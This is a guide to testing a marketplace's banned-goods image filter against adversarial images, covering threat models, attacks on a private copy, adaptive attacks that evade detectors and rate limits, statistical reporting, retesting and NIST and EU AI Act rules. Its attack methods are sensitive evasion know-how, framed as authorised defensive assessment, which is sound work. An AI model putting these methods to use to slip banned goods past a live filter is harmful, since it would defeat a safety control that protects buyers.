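The owner, or an assessor with the owner's written permission, starts by writing down the harm to prevent, which determines which errors count. For the marketplace, the harm is a banned item in a public listing, so the tester would attack photographs of banned goods and count a success when the filter permits one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the similar case of malware detection, where a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Attempts by rivals to get honest listings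 blocked need a separate test. If the endpoint has many labels, the tester also needs to define success exactly before testing, or a change from one correct label to another may count as a success.

The tester should next write down the attacker's access: whether the endpoint returns scores, how many uploads each account may make, and how many accounts an attacker could plausibly get. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker also knows how the defence works, which security researchers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The owner may keep some values secret, but only if they are easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work them out by sending queries. A fixed resizing method fails the second condition, because researchers have identified such methods in about 50 queries.

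The assessor then deploys a private copy of the function. The copy needs the same weights at the same precision, the same thresholds, and the same versions of the libraries that decode and resize images. Attacking the live endpoint would fill its request history with test images and might show banned goods to buyers. DeepAPI, the test server by Wu and colleagues, can't replace this copy because it doesn't run the owner's model.

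To check the copy, the assessor can send 300 ordinary files to both endpoints, including sideways phone photographs and PNGs with transparency. If all 300 answers match, the assessor can be 95% confident that the endpoints disagree on no more than about 1% of such files.

The next step is to measure clean accuracy by sending the endpoint photographs from real listings. Suppose the filter blocks 780 of 1,000 photographs of banned goods. The other 22% get through without any adversarial change, and if the errors were independent, a seller with five photographs of an item would have a 71% chance of getting at least one through. An owner who finds this should probably improve the classifier before worrying about adversarial images. A separate set of photographs of permitted goods shows how often the filter blocks honest listings.

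### Attacks on the copy

In the worst-case test, the attacker has the weights and code of the whole pipeline. Vassilev and colleagues write that the main reason to study attackers with full knowledge is to test a system against the worst case. A classifier that withstands such an attacker should also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse doesn't follow.

The attack should change the uploaded file, not the model's input, and the assessor should save each result in a format the endpoint accepts before scoring it. Where decoding or resizing leaves no usable gradient, the attack must approximate one. AutoAttack is a reasonable first attack on a classifier with many labels, but the two-label filter needs a different loss. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on an attack's default settings, because researchers tuned those settings on older defences. Running the attack at several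 perturbation limits, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16/255, shows how quickly accuracy falls as the limit rises.

For the transfer test, the assessor computes adversarial images on public models and uploads each image to the endpoint once. These surrogate models should be as similar to the target as possible and include the public model the developer started from, if there was one. As a baseline, the assessor also uploads images with random noise of the same strength.

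The query test needs a fixed budget. Results at 20, 100 and 1,000 queries per image would cover both the recent fast attacks and the older ones. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least one attack that uses no gradient and one that uses only labels. Testing 1,000 images at 1,000 queries each takes a million queries, which Wu and colleagues price at about $1,000 on a commercial service. They say most researchers use local models because of cost and speed.

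Querying the owner's function is much cheaper, at about $10 per million requests by the earlier estimate. At 0.3 seconds each, a million queries would take three and a half days if run one at a time. Because attacks on different images don't depend on each other, 50 instances running in parallel could finish in under two hours.

The test should also include crude changes to images. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of the optimisation that most research examines. The marketplace should try such changes on each banned photograph and count the attack as successful if any of them works.

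### The same attacks with the defences on

The assessor runs these attacks first with detectors, request histories and rate limits switched off, then with them on, and finally with them still on and the attacks adapted to them. If an attack succeeds on 35% of images without the defences, 8% with them, and 31% once adapted, the defences reduce its success rate by 27 percentage points before it is adapted but only four afterwards.

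To adapt an attack, an assessor starts with the description of the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a series of published defences. For each one, the researchers looked for reasons it might still be vulnerable, tested them, and then built a stronger attack. Vassilev and colleagues credit this method with getting past 13 of the defences. An assessor can do the same for the marketplace, for example by spacing out queries so that a check against the request history doesn't match them. The assessor can then remove one defence at a time to see which ones help.

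If the assessor doesn't clear the stored request fingerprints between runs, the first upload of the second run may match an image from the first run, which would make the detector look better than it is. If each instance keeps its own request history, the test copy needs as many instances as the live service.

A defence that rejects uploads also needs to be tested on clean images, at the same threshold as for attacks. Carlini and colleagues suggest a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of attacks caught against the share of clean images rejected as the threshold varies.

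### Working out the figures

Suppose the worst-case attack fools the filter on 273 of the 780 photographs that it had blocked. Then

$$\text{attack success} = \frac{273}{780} = 35\%, \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = \frac{780-273}{1{,}000} = 50.7\%.$$

The same test also gives an error rate of 49.3%, which includes the 220 photographs that the filter got wrong before the attack. All three figures are correct, so a percentage means little unless the report states which images are included.

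A sample also leaves uncertainty about the true rate. For $k$ successes in $n$ trials, with $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$, the standard Wilson formula gives the 95% interval

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

If an attack succeeds in 90 of 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 83% to 94%. For 273 successes in 780 trials, the interval is about 32% to 38%. If an attack never succeeds in $n$ trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, which is 1.5% for 200 trials.

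Confirming a very low failure rate therefore requires a very large test. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, estimates that verifying a model by its accuracy would require millions of samples under even the weakest safety-critical regulations. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that fewer than one image in a million fails takes about three million images with no failures. An attack can expose a weakness that random testing would miss. Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

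Comparing two versions of a filter is easier if the assessor keeps the result for every image. Suppose the old version withstands the attack on 507 of 1,000 photographs and the new one on 530. If these are treated as separate samples, the results differ by only about one standard error, which could easily be chance. But the per-image results might show that 60 photographs withstand the attack only on the new version and 37 only on the old. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven among 97 photographs would occur less than 3% of the time.

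Meyers also measures attacks by time, dividing the total attack time by the number of successes. If the 273 successes took 9.1 hours, the average would be two minutes per success. Faster hardware would lower this figure without any change in the model, so it is useful only alongside a description of the hardware.

These intervals describe only how this attack would do on more photographs of the same kind. A better attack might succeed more often, so the filter's true robust accuracy may be much lower.

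### Signs of a faulty test

When an attack fails, either no adversarial image exists within the limit or one exists and the attack didn't find it. Several results point to the second explanation.

| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Success doesn't rise with the perturbation limit | The attack gets stuck, or the defence hides the gradient |
| Some images survive even an enormous limit | The attack or its loss doesn't work on this model |
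| A one-step attack beats a repeated one | Poor step size, or a misleading gradient |
| A query, transfer or noise attack beats the worst-case attack | The defence hides the gradient |
| Doubling the number of steps raises success | The attack stopped too early |
| The attack also fails on an undefended model | An error in the attack's code or settings |

Raising the perturbation limit never makes an attack harder, so if success falls from 35% at 4/255 to 33% at 8/255, the attack at 8/255 has missed adversarial images that the attack at 4/255 found. At 255/255, the attacker can replace the photograph with any other image, such as a picture of a teapot, so success must reach 100% if the filter permits that image.

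Averages can hide the fourth sign. Suppose the worst-case attack fools the filter on 273 photographs and a label-only attack, with the same limit, fools it on 190. The worst-case attack looks stronger, but if it failed on 40 of those 190, it missed too much and needs fixing. Even before the fix, counting those 40 lowers robust accuracy from 50.7% to 46.7%.

Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) automate part of this work in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. They propose six indicators that detect when an attack's optimisation has gone wrong, along with a procedure for choosing the fix, and tested these on more than 15 models. They also found two kinds of failure that affect many popular attack programs, so an assessor can't assume that a well-known attack program works correctly.

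*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more direct check of the attack. The tester builds a new two-label classifier on the defended model's features, plants adversarial images that the attack should be able to find, and runs the attack on this classifier. If the attack found only 120 of 200 planted images, its failure to fool the defended model would be weak evidence that the model is robust.

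Passing every check doesn't prove that a test is sound. Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect some useless defences to satisfy all of it.

### What the report should state

The entries in this table are invented, but they show the level of detail that another assessor would need.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Filter version 14, 8-bit weights, with a checksum of the file |
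| Preprocessing | JPEG and PNG only; library versions; area averaging to 224 × 224 |
| Test images | 1,000 photographs of banned goods and 10,000 of permitted goods |
| Attacker's access | Weights and defences known; separate tests for transfer and for label access |
| Perturbation limit | L∞ of 4/255, applied to the upload before resizing |
| Success rule | The filter permits a photograph that it blocked before the attack |
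| Attacks | Names, settings, number of random starts and changes made for each defence |
| Query budget | 1,000 per image in the label-only test, with rejected queries counted separately |
| Worst-case result | 273 of 780 fooled (35%, interval 32–38%); robust accuracy 50.7% |
| False alarms | 150 of 10,000 permitted photographs (1.5%) |
| Latency | Median and slowest 1%, with and without the defences |
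| Cost | Price per million uploads, with and without the defences |

Carlini and colleagues also want researchers to publish their code and trained models, with a single command that runs the full defence on an image. A marketplace has good reason not to publish its filter, but it can store the same package privately for the next assessor.

### When to test again

New weights require a new test, even if the developer only retrained the model on more photographs. So does a change of numerical precision, since Vassilev and colleagues warn that quantisation can add weaknesses. A library update is also a reason to retest, because it can change how the function decodes or resizes images without any edit to the owner's code. The owner should also repeat the relevant attacks after changing a threshold, a defence or a rate limit, or after starting to return scores. A much stronger published attack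 is a reason to test again even if the function has not changed.

Adding memory or changing the region shouldn't affect the labels, so comparing them on ordinary files before and after is enough. Changing the number of instances matters if each one keeps its own request history.

The owner can save the adversarial files that succeed in a full test and send them to every new version between full tests, which costs about a cent per 1,000 files. If any still succeed, the new version still has a weakness. If they all fail, the new version may be just as weak, because the attack computed those files for the old one.

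### What NIST and the EU ask for

In their NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues state that mitigations need testing against strong adaptive attacks, and that developers should measure robustness together with accuracy and other properties, since improving one can worsen another. They warn that testing can't guarantee safety, so organisations that rely on a model for important decisions may need other safeguards. The taxonomy is voluntary, and it sets no pass mark because acceptable risk depends on the use.

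The EU's AI Act is binding, but its Article 15 covers only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as remote biometric identification, safety components of products and software that sorts job applications. A face recogniser in a cloud function could be among them, but a marketplace's filter for banned goods doesn't appear to be.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The article does not specify an attack, perturbation limit or minimum score.

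*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, points out that the duty applies to whole systems and not just models, which supports testing through the endpoint. It also notes that the Act doesn't define "consistent" performance or "lifecycle".

Technical standards should eventually fill in the details, and providers who follow the official ones are presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then, and the rest were still in development.

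Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.
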